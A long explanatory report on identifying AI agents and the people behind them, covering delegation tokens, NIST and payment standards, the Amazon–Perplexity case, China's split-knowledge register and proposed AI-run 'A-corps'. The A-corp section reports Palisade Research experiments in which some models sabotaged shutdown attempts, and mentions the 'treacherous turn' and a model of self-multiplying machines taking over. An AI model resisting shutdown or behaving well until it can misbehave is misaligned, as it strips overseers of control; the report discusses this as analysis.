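Much of the work on agent identity goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to any agents that the instance created or that created it. Each instance needs its own ID because two copies of the same system can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them.

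Chan and colleagues list what a shop would need before it could trust an agent's ID. The ID must be unaltered, it must come from the issuer it names, and it must belong to the agent presenting it. Existing technology can check most of this. The shop must also trust the issuer, and the details in the ID must be accurate. The paper deliberately leaves out these last two problems, which was reasonable for a first proposal, but they are the problems lenders had with Sam.

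The design also might not name the user. The paper suggests that, for privacy reasons, attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. In one of its examples, police investigating scam calls use the IDs to find the companies that run the agents, and those companies help them find the user. Whether the police can identify a real person then depends on the companies' customer records. The paper acknowledges that the police could probably have achieved the same result by tracing internet addresses, so the ID might only save them time.

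Seven months later, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design centred on the human user, with three tokens. The first describes the user and the second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs to authorise the agent and set its limits and expiry date. The delegation token refers to the other two, for instance by containing their fingerprints, so a thief can't attach Ruth's permission to a different agent.

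The paper requires a cryptographic link from the authorisation to the user's digital identity, but it accepts an ordinary email account as that identity, as well as stronger ones. An email account proves that somebody can read the messages sent to it. That may be enough for an agent that looks up calendar entries, but a shop offering $6,000 of credit should want much stronger proof of identity.

South and colleagues also worry that users may not mean what they sign. Instructions in ordinary language are easy to write but ambiguous, so the researchers suggest that an AI system translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. But the user may miss a mistake in the translation, or start clicking "approve" without reading if the software asks too often. A signature on a set of limits is therefore only moderate evidence that the user intended them.

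Later work has focused on distinguishing the agent from the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, agents using unmodified OAuth 2.0 often reuse their user's token, so a website can't tell Ruth from her agent. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has an "on-behalf-of" method that avoids this. The agent presents its own credential along with Ruth's token, and the login server issues a new token that lists Ruth and the agent in separate fields.

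This is real progress, because in a dispute the shop can then show that an agent placed the order and that Ruth didn't click the button herself. However, the user field still contains whatever identity the login system holds, which in Sam's case would be "Sam".

There is little evidence yet on how any of these designs perform in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, judged it too early to tell whether such frameworks would be effective or practical at scale. It listed cost, integration with older systems and resistance to tampering as open problems.

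### Official standards

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked industry what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last longer than a single task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a conference session on what NIST had learned from them. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It also plans a project to demonstrate how the technology could work.

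Identity is also one of the subjects of a broader programme, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative aims to produce technical standards and guidance for agents in business and government, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

The concept paper is about how to identify agents "in an enterprise architecture", meaning within an organisation's own systems. This is easier than identifying them in open commerce. An employer that finds an agent deleting files can look up which member of staff was running it, which an online shop can't do when the person running the agent is a stranger.

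For strangers, NIST has separate digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, finalised in 2025. They cover people who use government services online, and other organisations can adopt them. The guidelines set three levels of identity proofing. At the lowest level, the provider checks core details such as name and birth date against reliable records. The middle level requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous check that it belongs to the applicant. The highest level requires a trained staff member to deal directly with the applicant at a supervised site and collect a biometric, such as a facial image.

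An agent standard could require one of these levels for every principal. South and colleagues' design has no such minimum, so a shop would need to know which level the provider had used before deciding how much credit to risk. A single field in the token could carry that information, and OpenID Connect can already convey something similar about how a user logged in.

Other standards deal with the agent's operator rather than the user. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on "Web Bot Auth", a method for bots to sign their requests to websites. The operator publishes its public key on its own web domain, and the website looks the key up. A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who holds the matching private key. This proof is much more useful if the domain belongs to a well-known company than if the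 operator registered it yesterday.

### Payment schemes

Payment companies have a more direct interest in the answer, because they handle the money when a purchase goes wrong.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is designed mainly to prove what the user allowed. If Ruth is present at checkout, she signs the final basket, including its contents and price. If she is away, she signs her conditions in advance and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. The signed basket is better evidence of what she allowed, because she saw exactly what she was buying.

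Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, uses signatures much like those for bots. An agent that Visa has approved signs its messages, and the shop checks the signatures against public keys that Visa provides. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents before they can make payments and gives them a special token to use in place of the customer's card number.

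These three schemes rely largely on the KYC check Ruth's bank made when she opened her account, and none of them checks from scratch whether she exists.

| Standard or scheme | Who checks the person or firm? | How thoroughly, and how often? | Who loses if the check was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's digital identity guidelines | The identity provider | One of three levels, normally once at enrolment | Not specified |
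| OpenID-based designs for agents | The identity provider | No fixed minimum, normally once at registration | Not specified |
| Web Bot Auth drafts | Nobody, beyond control of a web domain | No identity check, though the bot signs its requests | Not specified, so usually the website |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The user's bank or wallet company | Their existing checks, mainly when the account opens | Depends on the rules of the payment method |
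| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The user's bank checks the user, and the card network approves the agent | The bank's KYC check, mainly when the account opens | For an invented cardholder, usually the bank |

The last column largely explains how much identity matters to a shop. If Sam's agent pays by card, Sam's bank pays the shop and then discovers that its customer doesn't exist. The bank checked Sam's identity and bears the loss when that check was wrong, so it has a reason to check carefully. If the agent buys on thirty days' credit from the shop, the shop bears the loss from an identity provider's mistake, and the provider may owe it nothing.

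When a thief uses Ruth's card online, by contrast, the shop usually has to return the money, unless her bank confirmed the purchase with an extra security step. US law limits Ruth's own loss on a credit card to $50. It is less clear what should happen when Ruth's own agent misunderstands her, because she authorised the agent but not that purchase. Signed limits should settle many of these disputes, but they won't help much when the agent stays within its budget and buys the wrong thing.

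Card schemes also don't protect victims who were never part of a payment. If Sam's agent publishes a false accusation or breaks into a computer, no bank covers the loss. The victim has to find the person responsible, and the only evidence may be a signature from an account opened with an email address.

### Passing authority to other agents

Ruth's agent may delegate to other agents, for example one to compare prices and another to complete the checkout. The shop then receives a chain of permissions instead of just one, and has to check each link back to Ruth.

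*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, would require services to check the entire chain of delegation. No agent could pass on more authority than it had, so Ruth's agent, with $6,000 to spend, couldn't authorize a sub-agent to spend $10,000. The person or agent delegating would also have to consent explicitly. The proposal recommends time limits and allows a maximum chain length.

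But suppose her agent gives two sub-agents $4,000 each. Neither grant exceeds $6,000, so each chain passes when a shop checks it alone, yet together the sub-agents can spend $8,000. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total across every shop. A bank already does this when both purchases go on one card, but separate shops offering their own credit don't.

Agents from different companies may also interpret the same permission differently. South and colleagues suggest that the agent receiving a permission reply with a formal statement of what it believes it may do, which the user or the sending agent then approves and records. For example, an accounting agent might reply that it has read-only access to two columns of one year's transactions. But if the sending agent approves the statement, no human has seen the terms.

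Users can deliberately break the link between parent and child agents. Chan and colleagues' design records that link, but it depends on the company that runs the agents noticing when one creates another. A user can avoid the record by copying an agent's instructions by hand into a new session, perhaps with a different company. The user then has two agents working on the same job, and no record connects them.

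Even an unbroken chain depends on its starting point. If five agents pass along a permission and each signs correctly, the last signature can be reliably traced to the account where the chain began. But if that account belongs to Sam, the extra signatures don't help show who is behind it.

### Stolen keys and cancelled permissions

Anyone who copies an agent's private key can sign orders as that agent. Suppose a thief copies the key on Monday, the agent's permission runs until Friday, and Ruth notices a strange order on Wednesday. She revokes the permission by telling the provider to cancel it early. The orders from Monday to Wednesday still carry valid signatures.

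How soon the cancellation takes effect depends on how often services check the credential. The builders of China's national agent identity system, He and colleagues, point out that if a service checks at each request, revocation takes effect at the next one. If it checks only when a session begins, an agent already connected might carry on until the session ends. Frequent checks reduce privacy, because an identity provider that answers every query can see where Ruth's agent shops. Permissions that expire sooner reduce the damage without so many queries, but Ruth has to renew them more often.

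Some measures make credentials harder to steal. *OpenID Connect for Agents* recommends that agents prove they have a private key, without revealing it, instead of using shared passwords. *AI Identity* describes "token vaults", which store the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. An attacker who tricks the agent then can't get the credentials from it, but he might still persuade it to use the reference for something Ruth didn't want.

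When a thief signs with a stolen key, the key's owner can be worse off than if there were no signature, because the signature looks like strong evidence against her. Chan and colleagues warn that too much faith in IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

The same doubt helps dishonest customers. Ruth could order the laptops, keep them and claim that a thief had her key, much as some people blame their own debts on identity thieves to clean up their credit files. Or she could lend the key to a friend for a fee. Whether the key was stolen, lent or used by Ruth herself, the shop sees the same valid signature and needs other evidence, such as the delivery address, to work out what happened. According to the paper, worries about reputation should discourage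 lending. That is plausible for a business that needs its ID every day, but somebody who registered an ID only to rent it out has no reputation to protect.

### Must an agent identify itself?

These standards help only when an agent presents a credential, and an agent that browses the web like a human can leave it out. Chan and colleagues suggest that services limit how quickly such agents can act rather than block them completely. They also note that people who run agents on their own computers would need an easy way to get IDs. But a service has to recognise agents before it can treat them differently, and Amazon went to court over an agent that it says was disguised.

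The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents in Amazon's store, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued within days. Its complaint alleged that Perplexity had "purposely configured" the software to hide the agent's activities (Insurance Journal, 2025).

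Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying. It argued that an assistant acting for a user has the same permissions as the user and so doesn't have to identify itself separately, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

The case initially depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the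 western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. It held that when someone sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges acknowledged that almost no case law addresses who is responsible for such agents. They avoided most of that question by treating the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed that passage.

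Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach and, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

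The courts have not decided whether an agent must identify itself. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two computer access laws. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, but it is a separate question whether Amazon can enforce that requirement against Perplexity, which is not the customer.

Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the day before it filed the new complaint, partly because it says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage, which sounds much like a token vault. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to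 which our customers have agreed".

It is unclear how much an honest agent would gain by identifying itself. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* interprets Amazon's original letter as allowing Perplexity to continue if its agents identified themselves as agents. But Amazon also insists on the right to turn agents away, and it has its own shopping assistant. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. If large websites use credentials mainly to keep agents out, developers will have good reason not to adopt them, however well the standards work.

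The dispute also shows that identifying an agent is different from identifying its user. A customer who sends Comet to buy something through her Amazon account has already given Amazon a name, a delivery address and a way to pay. Amazon wanted to know which software was using the account. The shop waiting for Sam to pay for six laptops has the opposite problem, because it may know which software placed the order and still have no real customer.

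## Can a national register trace an agent to a person without exposing that person?

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know that a real person will owe the money, but not necessarily that person's name. China has built a national identity system that lets a shop confirm that the government has verified somebody behind the agent, while only a legal authority can find out who. He et al. described the system in July 2026, before its planned launch. It should keep out invented people like Sam, and it hides customers' names from businesses. But victims depend on the state to find the person responsible, and the state can identify anyone who registers.

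### Two agencies with half the answer each

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also runs a national service for proving identity online. The service verifies who a person is but never receives a list of her agents. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's main economic planning agency, records those agents without learning her name. He et al. call this arrangement "split-knowledge binding".

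If a translator named Mei wants to register an agent, she opens the Center's app, which passes her to the ministry's app. The ministry checks her identity and scans her face to confirm that she is a live person. It then sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, say 7041. The ministry would give any other organisation a different number for Mei, so organisations can't use these numbers to match their records on her.

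The Center gives Mei a digital identifier, and she installs its connecting software wherever her agent runs. The agent generates a key pair, and the Center issues a credential that ties the agent's public key to her identifier. Each additional agent needs its own registration but no new face scan. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address. For a company, the government's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

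| | Mei's name | Number 7041 | Her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| State Information Center | No | Yes | Yes |
| CNNIC (the internet registry) | No | No | Yes |
| A shop | No | No | Yes |

When the agent orders six laptops on credit, it sends a fresh proof that the Center has linked it to a verified principal. The shop checks the proof and keeps a copy, which contains neither Mei's name nor her reference number.

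If Mei doesn't pay, a legal authority can start a trace. It compels the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, 7041, and then compels the ministry to identify the person with that number. Only the legal authority sees both answers, and nobody is required to tell Mei about the trace.

The government can also cut off a person's agents without learning her name. An authorised agency sends the Center a formal request to revoke her credentials, and her agents fail the check the next time a service asks for proof. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch" and admit they have not settled which agencies may request it, whether blocklisting someone cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how she could appeal.

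The identity check is far stronger than an email login. Sam could not register under his invented details, because the ministry compares applicants with official records and he has no face to scan. But a trace works only if the agent presented a proof or signed what it did, and an agent that breaks into a computer would normally do neither. Helper agents that share the main agent's connecting software also share its keys. A trace would therefore lead to Mei without showing which of her agents made the mistake, which is good enough for collecting a debt but less so for working out what went wrong.

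### Did the system launch?

He and his colleagues expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it happened. Their July paper gives no figures for users, misuse or traces, though they promise to report them later. Because some of the data belongs to the government, they may publish only rough bands, such as "more than 100,000 agents", or withhold a figure. They also promise not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

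Several similar Chinese schemes did start in 2026:

- In June the national standards agency announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to fix weak traceability, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). By late July, organisers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under them, as the business news outlet Yicai reported in 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).
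- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began trials of its own identity network. Xiamen became the second trial city in September, after Beijing, according to the state news site Xinhuanet, in 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In October the institute invited companies to apply, as the Securities Times reported in 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.
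- CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform that identifies agents through web domain names, certificates and a tamper-resistant public log, according to the trade site IT168, in IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026).

None of these reports mentions the split between the ministry and the Center, so the 2,000 codes are not evidence that anyone uses the system described by He and colleagues. The schemes may overlap or eventually merge. Until they do, a dishonest principal can choose whichever scheme has the weakest identity check, much as Sam's inventor kept applying until a lender said yes.

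### Does only attribution count?

He and colleagues justify the tracing power by arguing that only attribution gives a victim someone to sue. They accept that transparency, reputation and prevention are also useful, but they understate the value of all three.

A state that has to prove what a company did wrong needs details of earlier incidents as well as the company's name. California knows whose agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but its lawsuit over the attack alleges that OpenAI refused to give those details.

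A shop that can check a buyer's reputation may not need to sue. If it saw five unpaid orders in the buyer's history, it would refuse the sixth and be better off than if it had sent the goods and won in court. Prevention can also be cheaper than a trial, as when Ruth's signed limit stops her agent from ordering sixty laptops.

A victim can also get money back without attribution, as the shop does when Sam's agent pays by card and his bank bears the loss. So attribution is necessary only when the harm has already happened, nobody else covers it, and the victim wants the wrongdoer to pay. Bystanders are often in this position because they had no chance to check the agent's reputation or insist on payment by card.

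### What victims and shops give up

The shop can't find Mei by itself. It has to persuade a legal authority to start a trace, which is unlikely to be worthwhile for a small loss. Few authorities would compel two government agencies to help someone recover a sum like the C$650.88 that Jake Moffatt won from Air Canada.

He and colleagues defend this drawback on the grounds that any tool that let victims unmask an agent's owner would also help companies profile her. That is a fair point, but their paper is unclear about which victims can get a trace. It lists fraud, negligence and breach of contract as harms that call for attribution, but it also warns of "function creep", in which the state gradually widens a surveillance power. One of its examples is extending traces from serious crime to civil disputes, and an unpaid bill is usually a civil dispute. The shop therefore has no remedy under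 this system if the state traces only serious criminals, and tracing ordinary debtors too would be the function creep the paper warns about.

The design also makes bad customers harder to recognise. After failing to pay for the laptops, Mei could register a second agent, with a new address, new keys and a valid proof, and order from the same shop. The Center could see that both agents belong to 7041, but the shop could not. American banks at least shared a credit file that recorded Sam's defaults.

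One possible fix is to give each shop its own permanent number for Mei, as the ministry does for the Center. A shop could then refuse her second agent without learning her name, and two shops still couldn't match their records on her. But the next shop she approached would see her as a new customer.

Checking identity once per person creates a different weakness. Mei could register 500 agents after a single face scan. If she were a straw principal, whoever paid her would need her to pass the check only once. He and colleagues concede that requiring a scan for each agent would offer more protection.

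But repeated scans would burden honest businesses that start hundreds of short-lived agents. Face recognition works less well for some groups, so more scans would probably shut out more honest applicants. A yearly scan, or a cap on the number of agents per person, would be a reasonable compromise.

Finally, a trace may stop at the border. If Mei's agent buys from an American shop, no agreement between the two countries obliges the Chinese agencies to identify her. According to a prediction by He and colleagues, countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and trade between agents will split into the same two groups.

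### Can two agencies restrain one state?

The split protects people against some abuses. Because the Center holds the records of agents and the ministry holds the names, a thief who copied only one set couldn't link agents to people. This is a real advantage over a single database, given the theft of 153 million driver's licences from one American company.

It offers little protection against the government itself. He and colleagues state that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, and that no technical control would block an improper request. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to review the whole. The Center can also group all of Mei's agents into one profile of her activity, and a single request to the ministry would attach her name to it.

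The split is weaker than it sounds because the police belong to the ministry that holds the names. In a police investigation, they need help from only one agency outside the ministry, the Center.

He and colleagues propose that a system like this is acceptable when people have more to fear from companies than from the state and the courts credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. Where the second condition fails, they advise "do not deploy escrow here", using "escrow" to mean leaving the identity with a trusted party. They decline to say whether China meets both conditions.

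They are not neutral, since He's company owns part of the joint venture that operates the system and the other three work for public bodies involved in it. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, so it is hard to be confident that they would stop an improper trace. The case for using the system in China looks weak by the paper's own test.

### Wallets and divided keys

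The European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that holds people's official credentials, lets users choose what to disclose. If Ruth wanted credit, she could use it to show the shop her name. The wallet is designed for people and businesses and has no built-in way to register an agent.

He and colleagues object that a user can choose to reveal nothing, that approving each disclosure is impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions, and that the authorities have no built-in way to identify a user who won't cooperate. The first objection matters less for a shop, which can refuse credit to anyone who withholds their name. A shop that has the name can also sue without asking the state to trace the user. The objection is serious for a bystander, who had no transaction to refuse.

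The wallet's protection against governments also depends partly on law. EU rules forbid a credential's issuer from tracking its use without the user's permission. But in the current design, the issuer's signature on a credential is the same every time the user shows it. An issuer that obtained the signature, perhaps from a shop, could recognise it and link the purchase to the user.

Cryptography can impose a stricter limit by splitting the power to identify someone among several parties. In a simplified example, the key that unlocks Mei's name is the number 7. The designers draw the line y = 3x + 7 and give one point on it to each of three officials: (1, 10) to a judge, (2, 13) to a privacy regulator and (3, 16) to an ombudsman. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One official alone learns nothing about the key, because a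 line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use very large numbers, and in some of them the officials can unlock a name without assembling the whole key.

| | China's register | EU wallet | Divided key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reveal the name? | A legal authority that compels both agencies | The user | A minimum number of key holders |
| What prevents misuse? | Law and procedure | The user's choice, plus a legal ban on tracking | Mathematics, unless enough holders cooperate |
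| What can an injured bystander do? | Ask for a trace | Little, if the user refuses | Ask the key holders to unlock the name |
| What is the main weakness? | One state controls both agencies | Disclosure is voluntary | Lost keys or absent holders can block a proper trace |

He and colleagues concede that a divided key would resist abuse better than their own design. They reject it partly because it would require rebuilding the ministry's national identity service, and partly because the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. The second reason is weaker, because a judge appointed by the state can still refuse, and under a divided key enough refusals make the trace impossible. In China's system, an official who ignores the rules faces no technical barrier.

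### Registering what an agent may do

China's credential shows that a verified person is behind an agent but does not record what that person allowed the agent to do. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would cover both. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or firms. Legal instruments attached to that object would define the agent's authority, and software would evaluate them whenever the agent acts. A clause in an instrument can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

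Ruth's instrument might cap spending at $6,000 and refer to the law on business credit. If her agent tried to accept thirty days' credit, the software would check the order against both. It could easily apply the spending cap, but deciding whether the agent had taken reasonable care would be much harder, since lawyers can argue about that for months.

Blycha and colleagues make a good economic argument for this kind of record. If the law imposed strict liability on firms that use agents, and the firms had no practical way to limit or insure the risk, many would avoid agents. An insurer could price coverage more easily for an agent with recorded limits than for one whose limits were unrecorded.

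Getting agents onto the register is the difficulty. According to the same paper, staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and a firm can't register an agent it doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues also worry about unregistered agents that copy themselves, and discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That would go much further than China's system, which is voluntary under current law. But people will feel more pressure to join China's system as more services require proof.

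Hadfield and Koh give a reason to record what kind of agent is acting, as well as who is behind it. They describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If the market can't perfectly distinguish them from ordinary machines, they take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme. Registering owners alone would not prevent this outcome, because a verified person could own a mutant.

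### How much should a stranger be able to learn?

The strongest argument for hiding names is that people will use agents for ordinary but private tasks. In one week Mei's agent might book a medical appointment and look for a divorce lawyer. If every service required her name, each would hold a record that it could sell or that a thief could steal. Most of them would need only proof that she is a real person, not her name.

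This protection has limits. The agent's address is the same everywhere, so services that shared their records could track it from one to the next. If an agent books appointments for a single household, its bookings may soon reveal whose agent it is.

The strongest argument for revealing names is that it helps the people whom agents harm. A victim who knows the name of the person responsible can write to her, find out whether she has any money and perhaps settle the matter in a week. Under China's system, the victim has to wait for an official to act. A person whose name is on every order also has more reason to supervise her agent.

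Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different transactions. A shop that offers $6,000 of credit can reasonably ask for a name first, and a customer who objects can pay in advance. A proof that doesn't reveal a name is enough for a service that sells weather data for a few cents. A bystander benefits from any link between the agent and a person that a court can trace, provided the agent left evidence of that link.

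The hardest case is someone who has more to fear from the state than from any company, such as a journalist whose agent collects documents about corrupt officials. Hiding her name from websites does little to protect her if the police can recover it. She is safer with an unregistered agent, which she can legally use today, but fewer services will accept it as more of them require proof of registration.

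## Would giving AI agents their own companies make someone answerable?

China's register links an agent to a person. Arbel and colleagues would put a company between them, an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Victims could sue the A-corp by name. This works well if the company has money, but if it has none, a shop that sold it six laptops could be worse off than if it had dealt with the owner directly.

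### How an A-corp would work

Like any other company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. A national registry would list each A-corp under a unique string of letters and digits, because people confuse trade names. The registry would also hold the public keys that other firms need to check the A-corp's signatures.

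The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. If one of those agents signed an order for laptops, the A-corp would be bound by the purchase. It couldn't refuse to pay because the agent had exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can with a human employee.

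That helps the shop. But as with China's register, agents would seldom sign their accidents and crimes, and when they didn't, the rule taken literally would mean the A-corp had done nothing.

### Which human, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to solve two problems. One is "thin" identity, which means connecting an agent's action to the human behind it. The certificate identifies the A-corp, and the registry identifies its owner.

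Their paper is not entirely consistent about who could see the owner's name. It calls for public ownership records, but also suggests that a shop would normally see only the A-corp's credential, much as it sees a valid bank card, and that investigators could get the name later. It also doesn't explain how the registry would check that an owner exists.

"Thick" identity means working out which agent acted, with an agent defined as a unit that has stable goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues want the law to penalise that unit directly, because owners can't watch every decision their agents make. In the same way, the state can prosecute a Walmart employee who murders people, whether or not Walmart could have stopped him.

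A penalty deters only if it falls on the right party. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can take them. The law would need to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With AI, a single job may involve many copies of one model and several other models, and nobody can reliably tell which of them share goals.

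The proposed solution is to let agents group themselves by shared goals. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. If the A-corp has to pay damages, its managing AI has fewer resources. The manager therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will waste the money and the A-corp will fail. In theory, each surviving A-corp will behave like a single agent, without any official having to work out its goals.

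This proposal is ingenious but largely untested. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties. The simulation supports the claim that agents react to incentives, but not the much bigger claim that groups of agents would organise themselves into coherent, law-abiding firms.

The second pair of twins is a problem for A-corps too. If copies of the same model, with the same goals, run two A-corps and a court takes all the assets of the first, the second can carry on with the job. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that losing one company may deter a model less if it has copies elsewhere.

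Failure also comes too late for the victims, and an A-corp set up for a bust-out, as Sam was, is meant to fail. AI safety researchers worry about a similar "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that steady lawful profits would make misbehaviour less tempting, and that other A-corps would have their own reasons to stop a rogue one. This is plausible for a company that owns its assets, but one that runs on credit has less to lose and can take more as its credit limits rise.

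### Companies with nothing in them

An A-corp's owner would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues defend this partly because it encourages people to use A-corps instead of anonymous agents. They also argue that if an owner could not have prevented the harm, making her pay would deter nobody. This second argument ignores compensation, since the shop wants its $6,000 whether or not the payment deters anyone.

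They add that courts can already hold many owners liable under existing law. An owner who orders her agents to do something wrong is liable, and so is anyone who carelessly builds a harmful AI. Courts can also make owners pay a company's debts (called "piercing the corporate veil") if the owners mixed its money with their own, used the company for fraud or gave it too little capital.

Veil piercing is an unreliable remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi badly injured a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance, and William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. New York's highest court held that the company's having so little was not enough reason to make Carlton pay. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts made the owners pay in about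 40 percent of them. The rate was lower for torts, such as accidents (31 percent), than for contracts (42 percent), even though accident victims never chose to deal with the company. The study covered only cases that somebody thought worth fighting, so its figures don't show how often the owners of empty companies pay.

Arbel and colleagues want courts to be tougher on A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. Either change would help against Ruth, who is a real person with assets. But if the registered owner is Sam, a court that pierces the corporate veil will find no real person behind the company.

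They also expect customers to avoid A-corps that couldn't cover the damage they might do. That may protect a shop that offers credit, but a pedestrian needs the law to require a minimum amount of capital, a bond or insurance.

An owner could also do what Carlton's companies did and divide a business into many small parts, with one A-corp for each agent. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registration and capital would discourage this, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

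That is probably right about AT&T, but registration costs would hardly have deterred the New Jersey ring. New Jersey charges $125 to register a limited liability company, so the ring's 80 sham companies would have cost $10,000 to register, very little compared with what it stole. The cost of capital would not deter such a ring either unless the law set a minimum. A registration fee high enough to deter the ring would also deter Ruth.

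### Buying a company by email

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone can get a company without proving who they are. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for customers in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company and asked what documents the firm would need. International standards call for certified proof of identity, such as a notarised copy of a passport.

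The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some of the supposed customers came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others resembled corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

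The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for more documents later. Many firms never replied, and the experiment is more than a decade old. Still, it is a useful warning to anyone designing an A-corp registry that some firms will check owners badly if those owners are paying them.

A public register does not solve this if nobody verifies the entries. Britain has published the names of companies' owners since 2016, but for years it barely checked what people entered. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two. In November 2025, Britain began requiring owners and directors to prove their identities.

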